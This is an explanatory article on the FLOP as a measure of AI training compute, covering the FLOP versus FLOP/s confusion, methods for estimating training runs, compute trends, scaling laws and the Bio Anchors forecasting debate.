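# FLOP as a measure of AI: the unit, its confusion with FLOP/s, and its use in forecasts and law

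## What a FLOP is, and how to tell a quantity from a rate

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers. Floating-point is a computer's version of scientific notation. It stores each number as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point, so very small and very large numbers take up the same space in memory. Most of the arithmetic in modern AI uses floating-point numbers, and the number of operations used to build a system has become the usual measure of its size. Statisticians chart AI systems by this measure, as in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), and the European Union's AI Act uses it to identify the models that face its strictest rules.

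The operations counted are mostly those of training. Mechanically, a language model is a very long formula with N adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers split a large body of text into D tokens (words or pieces of words) and run them through the formula to predict each next token. The training program then measures how far off the predictions were, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Because each parameter takes part in a few operations for each token, the total grows in proportion to N times D. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide for users of Google's machine-learning software, gives a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

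### Distance and speed

A figure with "flop" in it may give the amount of arithmetic somebody did or the pace at which a machine does it. These differ as distance differs from speed. Nobody can say whether 400 kilometres is more or less than 100 kilometres an hour, but anybody can work out that the one takes four hours at the other. For computation the same relation reads:

FLOP = FLOP/s × seconds

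Here FLOP is a quantity of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s is the rate at which they are performed, in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, is rated at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s at a numeric precision common in training. In an hour it can perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP, according to the calculation in *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026). Real workloads almost never sustain the peak rate, so their hourly totals are usually lower.

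One common unit hides this multiplication in its name. A petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine does in one day at a steady 10^15 FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

A petaflop/s-day is a quantity, despite the "/s", because it multiplies a rate by a time, just as a kilowatt-hour multiplies a rate of energy use by a time to give an amount of energy. The AI Act's figure of 10^25 FLOP is about 116,000 petaflop/s-days. Writers often round the unit up to 10^20 FLOP, which adds about 16%. The forum post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* does this and calls the unit a "petaflop-day".

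Even specialists can confuse the quantity with the rate. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power as a lever for AI policy, explained the unit in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) with a sentence that described the petaflop/s, a rate, as lasting for a day. A reader with the username SolenoidEntity asked whether this was a typo and wrote the calculation out in words. The answer, 10^20 operations, was right to the nearest power of ten, although SolenoidEntity had written "ten to the power of five" instead of ten to the power of fifteen, the number of operations in a petaflop.

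### How the spellings diverged

Both meanings go back to the 1970s. An evaluation report on the Cray-1 supercomputer used "MFLOPS" in 1976 for millions of operations per second, and a paper by D. A. Calahan the next year defined FLOPS as the number of floating-point operations divided by the computation time. Numerical analysts wanted to compare the work two algorithms required, regardless of the machine, so they counted the "flops" in a calculation and left time out. In 1978 Cleve Moler and Charles Van Loan used the word for one multiplication and one addition together. The 1989 edition of *Matrix Computations*, the textbook by Gene Golub and Van Loan, redefined it as a single operation. That became standard, though some authors still count the pair as one flop.

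Outside numerical analysis, the rate became the more familiar meaning. In Vice's *What Exactly Is a 'Flop,' Anyway?* (2015), the computer scientist David Bader explained that FLOPS could keep rising while clock speeds stayed flat because chip makers were running more processors in parallel. His explanation makes sense only if FLOPS is a speed. In 2023, the online Oxford English Dictionary defined even the singular, FLOP, as an operation "per second".

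By 1997 there was already a notation that separated the two meanings. Netlib's *Terms*, a slide by Jack Dongarra from that year's supercomputing conference, uses "flops" for operations and "flop/s" for operations per second. (Dongarra also counted a division or a square root as four flops and a logarithm as eight, so a flop was not always one operation.) Not everyone adopted the slash. Twenty years later a doctoral student, Ajit Desai, asked on the mailing list of PETSc, a library for scientific computing, why its log listed both "Flops" and "Flops/sec" if FLOPS already meant "per second". The log showed that the processors together had done 3.181 × 10^14 FLOP in 678.2 seconds, and dividing the operations by the time gives the 4.690 × 10^11 FLOP/s on the next line. Barry Smith, answering for PETSc, agreed that the labels were confusing and blamed the English language, since nobody says that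 a calculation took "500 FLOP". Lukas van de Wiel (2017), in *FLOPS vs FLOPS/sec from PETSc -log_summary*, replied that PETSc should therefore disregard style and write FLOP for the count and FLOP/s for the rate.

Machine learning researchers adopted the numerical analysts' count and usually write it as FLOPs, with a small "s" for the plural. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* states that FLOPs equal FLOPS times time, so only the case of the "s" distinguishes the amount of work from the speed. Other authors don't always follow this convention. In *Completing the GPU Performance Picture* (October 2026), Ben Sander, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, used "Peak FLOPs" for a chip's theoretical speed and "Typical Attained FLOPs" for a sustained speed. Prefixes don't show which meaning is intended either. A "petaflop" computer runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, while the petaFLOP that Our World in Data uses to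 chart training is 10^15 operations.

### Two mistakes

The post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* appeared on the forum LessWrong by October 2022. A reader asked for a case in which the abbreviation had caused confusion, and another participant shared a message from the chat server of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. Its writer had put the human brain at about 10^16 "flops" and the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 10^23 "flops". The writer divided the second figure by the first, concluded that GPT-3 had used ten million times more computing power than the brain, and wondered why this had not already produced an AI as general as a human.

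The brain figure is an estimated speed. The GPT-3 figure is a total. Dividing a total by a speed gives a time:

10^23 FLOP ÷ 10^16 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

So GPT-3's training took as much arithmetic as such a brain would do in four months. The user Daniel_Eth made this correction, rounding the time to 100 days, and it also appears in *All of Daniel_Eth's Comments + Replies*. The participant who passed the message on had asked its writer which unit each figure was in but did not get a clear answer. Daniel_Eth was still almost certain, because the fastest supercomputer of the day reached about 10^18 FLOP/s, so no machine could have trained a model at 10^23 FLOP/s.

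The puzzle in the message disappears once the units are restored. At 10^16 FLOP/s, a young adult's brain would have performed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in twenty years, about sixty times GPT-3's total. These numbers are uncertain. Daniel_Eth put typical estimates for the brain nearer 10^15 FLOP/s, give or take a few powers of ten, and using that value would increase the 116 days to about three years.

Lawyers have made the reverse mistake, attaching "per second" to a total. In its guidelines for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives the AI Act's upper threshold as a cumulative 10^25 floating-point operations, which it abbreviates to FLOP. But the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says the Commission defines training compute as the "cumulative number of floating point operations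 per second", and the firm's website still carried the phrase in January 2026. The phrase contradicts itself because speeds do not accumulate over a training run. Chambers' legal guide *Navigating the EU's AI Act* also explains FLOP as the number of calculations done "every second". Other lawyers got the unit right, as in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), which gives it as "floating-point operations".

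WilmerHale's numbers are correct, but the words "per second" could mislead a reader who takes them literally. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 H100 chips, with a combined rating of roughly 10^19 FLOP/s, and compares that speed with the threshold of 10^25. The developer would seem to be a million times below the threshold, but the chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days if they could run at their full rating.

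The size of a figure can show that someone has written FLOP/s where FLOP was meant. A rate of 10^25 FLOP/s would take ten million supercomputers of 10^18 FLOP/s each, or about ten billion H100s. No developer has that much hardware, so a legislature would have no reason to write a rule for it. But one of those supercomputers running at full speed would perform a total of 10^25 FLOP in 116 days.

### Proposals for a cleaner notation

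Like van de Wiel before it, the LessWrong post recommended dropping "FLOPs" altogether and writing FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s for the rate. Epoch AI, a research institute whose database of AI models underlies much of the work on trends in computing, uses FLOP for the quantity in both its database notes, *Estimation*, and its guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim used FLOPs for the quantity and "FLOPS or FLOPs/s", occasionally "FLOP/s", for the rate. A later comment in the LessWrong thread says that Heim had since recommended FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s, or failing that FLOPS, for the rate.

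Some participants wanted to go further and drop "floating-point" from the term. Much of the arithmetic in AI now uses whole numbers rather than floating-point numbers, and Heim had criticised the term for that reason. "Operations" and "operations per second", or OP and OP/s, would cover both kinds. The commenter who leaned towards this change doubted that people would adopt it.

The same commenter made the most developed case against the proposal, arguing that FLOPS was the usual abbreviation for the rate and that FLOP was unsatisfying as a plural and unlikely to stick. The commenter also thought the ambiguity did little damage, perhaps making confusion between totals and speeds a quarter to a half more common, from a low base, so it was better to keep the notation most readers knew. The commenter conceded that FLOPs for the count was rare outside futurist circles, and that futurists should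 perhaps stop using it. A reply pointed out that people already write units without a plural "s", as in 5 m and 5 V, and a further comment accepted this for writing. Speech was harder because people add the "s" without thinking, and Daniel_Eth suggested saying the words in full. The same disagreement came up under another LessWrong post, *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, where one commenter defended FLOPs because it "usually reads better" and another answered that clear communication mattered more.

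How much harm the old spelling does is hard to settle. The estimate of a quarter to a half was one person's impression. However, a participant who published figures for training compute reported that readers often took them for a measure of performance, and attributed this partly to readers not understanding what the figures measured. The legal notes support that explanation, since WilmerHale wrote the unit out in full and Chambers used the recommended FLOP, without an "s", yet both described it as a speed. A better abbreviation helps readers who know that there are two things to tell apart, but does little for those who have only met one of them. There is still a good case for FLOP and FLOP/s, because the slash adds only one character and a reader can check it, whereas the difference between FLOPs and FLOPS disappears in speech and in headings set in capitals.

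### Deciding what an unclear figure means

Spelling is the weakest clue to whether an ambiguously labeled figure is a quantity or a rate. "FLOP/s" can safely be read as a rate unless a unit of time follows it. Other spellings need checking, roughly in this order.

1. Ask what the figure describes. Chips, clusters and brains have speeds. A training run that has finished has a total.
2. Read the words around it. "Peak", "throughput" and "performance" go with a rate, "cumulative" and "used to train" with a quantity. A "-day" or "-hour" at the end makes a quantity of whatever comes before it. Where the wording conflicts, as in WilmerHale's note, the thing described in step 1 decides.
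3. Try the number as a rate by dividing it by 10^15, about the rating of one H100. If the answer is more chips than anyone owns, the figure is a quantity. This works well for 10^23 and above and badly for small figures: 10^18 could be the speed of a thousand H100s or the work that one of them does in 17 minutes.
4. If doubt remains, go back to the document that the figure came from and look for the calculation behind it. Multiplication by a length of time gives a quantity, and so does multiplying parameters by tokens.
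5. Before comparing two figures, write FLOP or FLOP/s after each. Two quantities, or two rates, give a ratio. A quantity divided by a rate gives a number of seconds.

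## How to count the operations in a training run

One way to count the operations in a training run starts from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, and the other starts from the number of chips and how long they ran. OpenAI used both methods in its 2018 analysis "AI and Compute", and Epoch AI uses both for its database. Epoch AI prefers the first when it has a choice, because the second usually requires assuming how much of their capacity the chips used.

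### Counting from the model

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. For a model with N parameters, the forward pass, in which the model turns a token into a prediction, therefore takes about 2N FLOP.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. At each layer of the model the program calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters. It also calculates how the error depends on the numbers that came into the layer, because the preceding layer needs this for its own calculation. Epoch AI's 2022 guide puts the cost of each calculation at roughly that of the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP. Changing the parameters adds little, since the program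 does it once for a whole batch of tokens. This gives the rule of thumb of 6N FLOP per token, and over D tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total and probably reached it the same way.

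The rule works less well for small models. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for training the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still follow, and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. That model has 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 9.6 × 10^18, nearly 40% too much. The difference comes mostly from about 62 million parameters in embedding tables, which the program uses to look up the numbers that represent each token, without doing any arithmetic. Without those parameters, the rule gives 6.8 × 10^18. The same kind of table holds only about half a percent of the parameters in Llama 3.1 405B.

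### Counting from the hardware

The second method extends the relation between speed and time to a whole cluster:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The peak is the chip maker's rating, and utilization is the share of it that went into training. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers the larger versions too, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and Meta reports a utilization of 38% to 43%. At 40%:

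30.84 × 10^6 h × 3,600 s/h × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware total is 16% more than the count from the model. One likely reason is that 6ND leaves out the comparisons a model makes between tokens in the step called attention. Nvidia's layer-by-layer count for this model is 2.65 × 10^12 FLOP per token, 9% more than 6N. If Meta's utilization figures include attention, the hardware total does too.

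Lost time could account for a similar amount. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and says only that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time. Its figure for chip-hours is the total needed for training, which may include idle hours. A later training stage also used about 800 billion tokens of longer texts. If these came on top of the 15.6 trillion, they add at least 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5%. Together the three explanations would more than close the gap between the two methods, so probably not all of them apply in full. The methods would agree at a utilization of 34.5%.

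### Peak ratings and numeric precision

A chip has a separate peak rating for each numeric precision, the number of bits it uses to store a number. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic, so the ratings rise as precision falls. The H100's 8-bit rating is 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit rating. Its rating for the 64-bit numbers used in scientific computing is far lower. Newer chips also have 4-bit ratings, which are higher still.

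Data sheets often also list a "sparsity" rating, which is twice the ordinary one. It applies when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. Epoch AI's guide notes that Nvidia's sheet for the A100, the H100's predecessor, marks these figures with an asterisk, and warns that they are relevant only to running a finished model. The H100's 16-bit rating with sparsity is easy to mistake for its 8-bit rating without sparsity, because both are 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The correct rating for ordinary 16-bit training is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

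A FLOP count does not adjust for numerical precision. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, and for older models that used integer arithmetic, it counts those operations instead.

### Why chips run below their rating

The rating is the speed of a chip whose arithmetic units are never idle. In practice they wait for data from memory, which has sped up less than arithmetic has, and for results from other chips in the cluster. Utilization tends to be lower on larger clusters. Meta's fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384 because Meta kept the overall batch size the same, which left each group of chips with less work at a time. Nvidia reached 54% in a 50-step benchmark of the same model on 2,304 H100s. At that utilization, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would have taken about 21 million chip-hours instead of 31 million.

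These percentages are all model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, which Google researchers defined in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. Another Google paper, *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), explains it as the observed throughput divided by what the same hardware would achieve at its peak, with no delays for memory or communication. For training, that means:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP the model requires per token) ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s)

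Training a model with N parameters is counted as 6N FLOP per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) sets out the PaLM version of this formula, which adds a term for attention.

Chips often perform more operations than a model requires because they do some of the work twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but a large model produces more of them than the chips can store, so developers can discard them and calculate them again later. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) found that recalculating all of them added 30% to 40% to the running time. Repeating the forward pass raises the work done from 6N to about 8N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters. Hardware utilization includes the repeated work and model FLOP utilization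 (MFU) does not, so an MFU of 42% corresponds to a hardware utilization of about 56%. By avoiding most of the repetition, Korthikanti and colleagues raised the MFU for a model of 530 billion parameters from 42.1% to 54.2%. An estimate based on chip time and hardware utilization will therefore be up to a third larger than the count from the model.

Developers often don't publish their utilization, so the estimator has to assume a value. In 2022 Epoch AI suggested 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The figures available at the time ranged from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. Epoch AI's current documentation gives 30% to 50% as typical for large distributed runs. In an analysis of what drives the growth of training compute, Epoch AI estimated that utilization grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but the estimate was based on only 22 models and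 its 90% interval included the possibility of no growth.

A recent run shows how far off the default can be. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection AI describes training its model Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. It measured MFU against a 16-bit peak of 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s and got 21% when the run was going steadily, or 18% with the slow periods after restarts. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model. The hardware method then gives:

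6,144 × 21.9 days × 86,400 s/day × 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.18 × 0.77 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, within about 8% of the total. The chips' useful output over the 21.9 days averaged about 13% of their peak. An estimate based only on the chips and the dates would therefore have been 2.3 times the actual total assuming 30% of peak, and nearly four times assuming 50%.

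Beam's utilization was lower partly because the newer chip has a higher rating. The GB300's rating is 2.3 times the H100's, so at 21% utilization each GB300 still delivered about 470 × 10^12 FLOP/s, compared with 400 × 10^12 for each of Meta's H100s. Beam's design also requires chips to pass tokens to one another more often than Llama's does.

### Errors of two times and eighteen times

Chip makers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, even though the hardware usually performs them as one instruction. Some papers and some profiling software count the pair as one, as numerical analysts did in the 1970s. Epoch AI doubles these figures. A reader who doesn't will get half the true total and may mistake the difference between the two methods for poor utilization.

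Mistakes about precision can be larger. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported training for a week on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, but didn't report the precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Those two omissions leave a fourfold uncertainty in the operation count. Even when the precision is known, the utilization must be measured against the chip's peak rating at that precision. On 576 H100s, Nvidia's Llama benchmark processed 1.6 times as many tokens per second at 8 bits as at 16, but the rating is twice as high at 8 bits, so MFU fell from 55% to 44%. Multiplying the 8-bit rating by the 16-bit utilization would overstate the work by a quarter.

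The worst of these errors comes from using the wrong N. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Beam has 256 experts in most layers and uses eight for any one token. Only the parameters used for a token, called the active parameters, add to its operation count. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

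With active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With total parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is 18 times too high, and would wrongly put the model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead of well below it. The mistake can be caught with the hardware method. DeepSeek used 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same ratings at 8 and 16 bits. To perform 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, each chip would have had to run at more than three times its 8-bit peak. The correct total implies that the chips ran at 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit numbers, but an estimator who therefore used the 8-bit peak and assumed the usual 30% to 50% utilization would also get too high a total.

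Researchers now generally use the active parameter count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does so and calls 6ND the standard approximation. The software for *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, uses the active count when it is available and the total otherwise. Using the total for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would inflate the MFU by the same factor of 18.

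### Long texts and reinforcement learning

The attention work that 6ND leaves out grows with the length of the text. In the PaLM formula, it is 12 FLOP per token times the number of layers, the width of each layer and the number of tokens in the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers of width 16,384, that is 2.0 × 10^11 FLOP per token in texts of 8,192 tokens. At 131,072 tokens it is 3.2 × 10^12, more than the 2.4 × 10^12 from 6N. The formula overstates the work somewhat because it counts comparisons of each token with every other, whereas a language model compares a token only with those before it. Software that skips the other comparisons halves the attention work.

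Developers can also design a model so that attention takes few operations. Five out of every six layers in Beam compare each token with at most the 512 nearest tokens, and attention made up only about 2% of the operations in its main training stage. Reflection leaves attention out of its MFU. When it later trained Beam on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, the reported MFU dropped to 7.7%, and some of that drop may come from attention operations that the measure doesn't count.

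Reinforcement learning causes a bigger problem for the rule. In this stage the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes a forward pass, about 2N FLOP per token, and training on it takes another 6N per token. Attempts that the developer discards still use 2N per token but aren't counted in D. If another model does the scoring, its operations add to the total.

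Leaving out later training would hardly change the count for DeepSeek-V3, because training after the main stages took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. Two years later, Reflection ran reinforcement learning for Beam on about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks, using more than twice the chip-days of the model's main training. For each chip that was training, between 3.9 and 5.4 were generating text. Chip-days are a poor guide to FLOP in this case, because generation tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle while it fetches parameters from memory. Still, the reinforcement learning would have matched the main stage's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips had averaged just 6% of their 16-bit peak. Applying 6ND to Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would miss all the reinforcement learning. Comparisons between databases can also be affected, because Epoch AI records fine-tuning,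 including any distinct phase that starts from an already trained model, in a separate column from the main total.

### When the developer publishes neither N nor D

For some prominent models, neither method has reliable inputs. Epoch AI then looks for secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run, which is how it got its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.

Epoch AI can also estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. It collects models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds where the model's scores fall on these curves and combines those positions with anything else it knows about the developer's resources. To test the procedure, it hides some of the scores and checks that the estimates remain reasonable.

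The method's weak point is its assumption that equal scores mean equal compute. A developer with better data or training methods gets higher scores from the same number of operations, so the curve would overestimate its model's compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only those at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are themselves based on benchmark scores.

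Epoch AI gives its figures one of three labels, each with a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The interval for a speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore runs from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. GPT-4 has a "Speculative" label. The label covers the parameter count and the amount of data as well as the compute, and describes whichever is least certain, so a compute figure may be more reliable than its label suggests. It may also be less reliable, because Epoch AI treats a hardware estimate as "Confident" if its only guess is a utilization between 30% and 50%, and for Beam a guess of 50% would have missed by more than a factor of 3.

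## How FLOP counts are used to track and forecast AI progress

Training compute became a yardstick for AI progress with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). Its researchers thought that algorithms, data and computation drove the field, and they charted computation because it was much the easiest to measure. They counted the operations that went into a single model, expecting this to track the power of the best models more closely than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre would. The count for the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. (The first version gave 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded the next day.)

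Between 2018 and 2021, the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled, whereas on OpenAI's trend it would have doubled about ten times, according to the forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. OpenAI had fitted its trend to only about 15 models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120, and estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and about every ten months for the large corporate projects that began around 2015.

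The choice of what to count can matter as much as the number of models. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was at the top of OpenAI's chart with 300,000 times the 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, or about 1.4 × 10^23. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20, about 200 times less. The lower figure is close to the compute needed to update the network's parameters, so the difference is probably the compute used for the games that the program played against itself to produce its training data.

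Epoch AI's headline figure is that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. The regression published with it, on 428 models, gives 4.7 times, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives five times a year since 2020. Breaking down the growth since 2018, Epoch AI found that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

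The largest runs in Epoch AI's list are all from 2025: xAI's Grok 4 (5.0 × 10^26 FLOP) and Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26), and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10^26). In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, by then 14 months old, as the largest known run. If training compute had kept growing fivefold each year, a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP should have appeared by then. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have stopped publishing enough to show it. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that its largest ones may have taken more.

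### The scaling laws

A growing count would mean little if it had no known connection to what models can do. Jared Kaplan and colleagues supplied part of that connection in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. With C for training compute in FLOP, they found roughly:

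loss ∝ C^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. The trends spanned six orders of magnitude, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). A developer could fit the curve to small runs and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying for it.

The law assumes that the developer divides the compute well between parameters and text. Under the 6ND rule, a developer can use the same number of operations to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

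Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they fitted a law with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters (N), and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens (D). The two exponents were close, so parameters and tokens should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. That works out at around 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result largely to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The rate should shrink towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length,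 which made the shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

DeepMind tested the new scaling law on two models with nearly the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests and scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a difference that could not have been predicted from their FLOP counts alone.

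### From a brain's speed to a date

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used training compute to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (usually called Bio Anchors), estimates how many FLOP it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford them.

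Cotra's forecast starts with the FLOP/s needed to run a transformative model. Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that matching the human brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with 10^15 as the central figure. One of his methods multiplies the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals per second and by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would be less efficient than a brain and would need about 10^16 FLOP/s.

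Each anchor in the report turns a speed into a total in a different way. In round numbers:

| Anchor | Rate × time | Training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s | 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^16 FLOP/s × 1 s × 10^15 examples | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^16 FLOP/s × 10^3 s × 10^15 examples | 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
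| Neural network, long horizon | 10^16 FLOP/s × 10^6 s × 10^15 examples | 10^37 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 s | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does while growing up, which is taken to last 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra gave it little weight, partly because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The much larger evolution anchor counts the computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems over about a billion years, at a combined 10^25 FLOP/s.

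The neural-network anchors use scaling laws instead. Cotra estimated how many parameters a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have, and from that how many training examples it would need, on the order of 10^15. The horizon is how long the model must act before its performance can be judged. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while a research project might take months. Each of these anchors covers a thousandfold range of horizons, and the table shows the short end of each range. Another anchor, with 10% of the weight, based the parameter count on the size of the human genome. Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

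To turn FLOP into dates, Cotra projected how much compute a developer could buy. She assumed about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, doubling every two and a half years, and a largest training budget of $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years up to 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest economy. For 2025 that gives:

10^9 dollars × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is close to this, so the supply side of the forecast has been accurate so far. The forecast also assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years. If the requirement was 10^31 FLOP in 2020 and halved every two and a half years, it would be 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2025, about 6,000 times what the budget buys. That ratio would then halve 1.3 times a year, and the budget would cover the requirement around 2035. Cotra repeated this calculation over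 the whole range of anchors and got a median date of about 2052. In 2022 she revised it to 2040.

### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, criticized the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that forecasters can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He thought researchers would probably build advanced AI with a method nobody had yet found, and that the computation required would depend on that method. Yudkowsky pointed to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 estimated the brain's speed at 10^13 operations per second and expected machines to match it by about 2010. Moravec compared only the speeds of brains and machines and left out training, which is central to Bio Anchors. Yudkowsky replied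 that each new version of the method corrects the previous version's mistake but keeps the same faulty premise.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the report less as a prediction than as a rough bound. If developers could eventually afford to reach transformative AI by brute force, a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. This is a good answer to people who think such AI is centuries away, but a much weaker defence of 2052 as a median. Yudkowsky's criticism stands on that point, because an upper bound is consistent with both 2030 and 2050.

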